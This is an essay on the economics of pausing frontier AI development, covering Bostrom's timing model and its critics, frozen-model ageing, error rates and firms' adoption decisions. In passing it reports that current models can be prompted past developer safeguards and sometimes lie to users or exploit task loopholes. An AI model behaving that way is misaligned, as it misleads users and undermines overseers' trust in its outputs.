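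In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400. If it kills everyone with probability p, they can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%. His fuller models allow for safety research and people's preference for years that come sooner. He concludes that it would often be best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

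If Bostrom is right, a long pause at today's level would cause an extremely large loss even if frozen models became many times more valuable. Better complements might help today's models speed up medical research, but nothing in the history of technologies whose core stopped improving suggests a gain anywhere near as large as that loss.

His result depends on counting only the interests of people alive now. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the question of how best to reduce the risk to humanity as a whole, and that he left out other important factors. Critics object that the simplest model would approve of killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, appeals to the same interest in staying alive but reaches the opposite conclusion, writing in *full speed ahead*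 that the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replies more directly in *Stop!* (2026). He agrees that advanced AI can save lives but argues that this doesn't require superintelligence. He says companies have only begun to deploy the benefits of today's models, and researchers could also build specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scher and colleagues' agreement would leave some room for such models, since it allows training runs of up to 10²⁴ operations with approval.

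Ralston's reply makes the loss from a pause look smaller, because specialized models could supply part of what general ones would have. He does not estimate how large a part, so we can't conclude from his argument that the loss would be small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If specialized models could do only half of that, the loss would still be enormous.

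Amodei has called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. This argument is about risk and would hold even if frozen models gained no value from complementary innovation.

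### How AI differs from motors and engines

AI has spread much faster than factory electrification did, at least measured by the number of people who have tried it. A company can start using a model in minutes, without a new building. But diffusion also depends on how much firms use AI once they have access. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and they set d at only 10% because those firms used it for few tasks.

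Reorganization is still the slow part. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, claims that adapting to AI will take decades and has not really started, even in software engineering. This is a judgment, and decades may be too long an estimate. Firms can undo a bad AI workflow far more cheaply than a French mill owner could replace a badly shaped mill, so they should need less time to find a good one.

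AI can also help build its own complements, which no motor could do. The same essay speculates that coding agents could one day write separate software for each person or team, so nobody would have to adapt to a program made for billions. AI models can already build good scaffolds for one another, though a pause would also freeze their skill at building them.

The work people still do themselves remains a bottleneck, and *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* adds that some of it may take longer if the workflow doesn't suit what AI produces.

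Training data also lacks much of the knowledge a model needs. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that companies keep valuable knowledge secret and that employees never write down much of how they do things. A motor needed no such knowledge to turn a lathe. Companies can supply this knowledge to a frozen model through instructions and searchable records, so complements could add value here for years. Somebody has to write those records first, which takes time even when the software is ready.

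### How a frozen model would age

An electric motor from 1900 could turn a shaft just as well in 1925. A model's knowledge, however, ends with its training, so it goes out of date as laws, prices, scientific results and programming tools change. A model frozen in 2026 would not know the tax rules of 2031 unless somebody supplied them.

Search tools and up-to-date documents can fill many of these gaps without changing the weights. They work best for separate facts, such as a new tax rate. They work less well when a whole field has changed, because the model has to process much more text for every task, which costs more, and it may still follow outdated patterns from its training. For example, it might write code in a new programming language in the style of an older one.

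A frozen model could also become easier to attack. Scher and colleagues note that it is still fairly easy to word requests that get today's leading models to produce output their developers tried to prevent. If developers could not retrain a model, each new trick would keep working until someone built a filter around the model to catch it.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly ageing would reduce a leading model's value, so any rate is a guess. If ageing lowered the ceiling in the five-year example by 3% a year, value after five years would be about 59 instead of 64. Value would peak at about 70 in the eleventh year, then fall as ageing took away more than better complements added. Earlier cores with fixed performance lost value mostly because something better replaced them, but a frozen model could lose value even if nothing better appeared.

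A pause that allows fine-tuning would remove much of this problem, because developers could train existing models on recent material. New models below the size limit would also have up-to-date knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at their limit will be more capable than models of that size are now, so some might replace older models for ordinary work.

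### Errors that block whole uses

A core can be good enough on average and still fail too often for a particular job. Suppose an AI agent handles an insurance claim in 20 steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. It completes only about 67% of claims without a mistake, so a person has to check them all. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 98% without a mistake, and the insurer might check only a sample. A small improvement in the core could therefore make a new way of working possible, much as better engines made steamships practical on long routes.

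Scaffolding can also correct some errors. A check that caught and corrected half of them would raise the share of correct claims to about 82%. This is harder if the same model does the checking, because it may miss the mistakes it tends to make. Scher and colleagues write that current models also sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in a task, despite their developers' efforts, and a company can't easily plan around that.

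Users would at least have time to learn where a frozen model fails. When a new model arrives every few months, the weak points change, and checks built for the old model may become useless. With a fixed model, an insurer could collect several years of mistakes, learn which kinds of claims cause them and send those claims to a person. Some uses that look impossible when a model is new may become safe this way, but jobs in which every case is different would gain little.

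### Would adopters stop waiting?

Rosenberg argued that firms put off adopting a technology when they expect a better version, which suggests that a pause would speed up adoption. Mollick similarly holds that if AI progress slowed, businesses would have more time to adapt and their costs would fall, according to a summary of his views in PulseAugur's *Economist: AI progress curve expected to slow, but hasn't yet*.

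Faster adoption could make up for a pause only if models would otherwise have improved slowly. If the ceiling in the example would have grown by 5% a year without a pause, users of frozen models would have to close just over 20% of the gap each year, instead of 15%, to reach the same value by the fifth year. With 20% growth, no speed of adoption would be enough, because the value without a pause would be 114, above the frozen ceiling of 100.

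There is little direct evidence that firms are waiting for better models. In the survey of American factories, managers most often gave cost and the lack of a suitable use as their reasons for not adopting the technology. Subscribing to a model is cheap, and a firm can usually switch to a newer one without starting again. Waiting makes more sense before an expensive change, such as rewriting old software or retraining a whole department, and a pause might lead firms to make those changes sooner.

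However, firms would stop waiting for better models only if they believed the pause would last. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed agreement in force until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades, but they say the political will for it does not yet exist. A firm that expected the agreement to collapse within two years would keep waiting. If firms did believe the pause would last, a start-up counting on the next model to make its product reliable would probably close.

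### Would researchers turn to complements?

A pause would leave many skilled people without large models to train, and some would presumably turn to scaffolding, testing and software for particular industries. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's theory, researchers likewise build components for a core that is no longer changing. But investors might not fund this work, since they have backed AI companies partly in the hope of far better models. If they withdrew, there could be fewer researchers in AI altogether.

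A lack of relevant skills would also limit the move. Someone who knows how to train a model on thousands of chips doesn't necessarily know how a hospital schedules its operating rooms. The most useful complements may have to come from nurses, accountants and factory managers who have learned what the models can do, and a pause would not free any of their time.

The rules would matter most for work closely tied to the models. If they limited only large training runs, a researcher could move from training a model to making it cheaper to run, and every existing user could benefit within months, but under a broad reading of *Article VIII* that work could be illegal.
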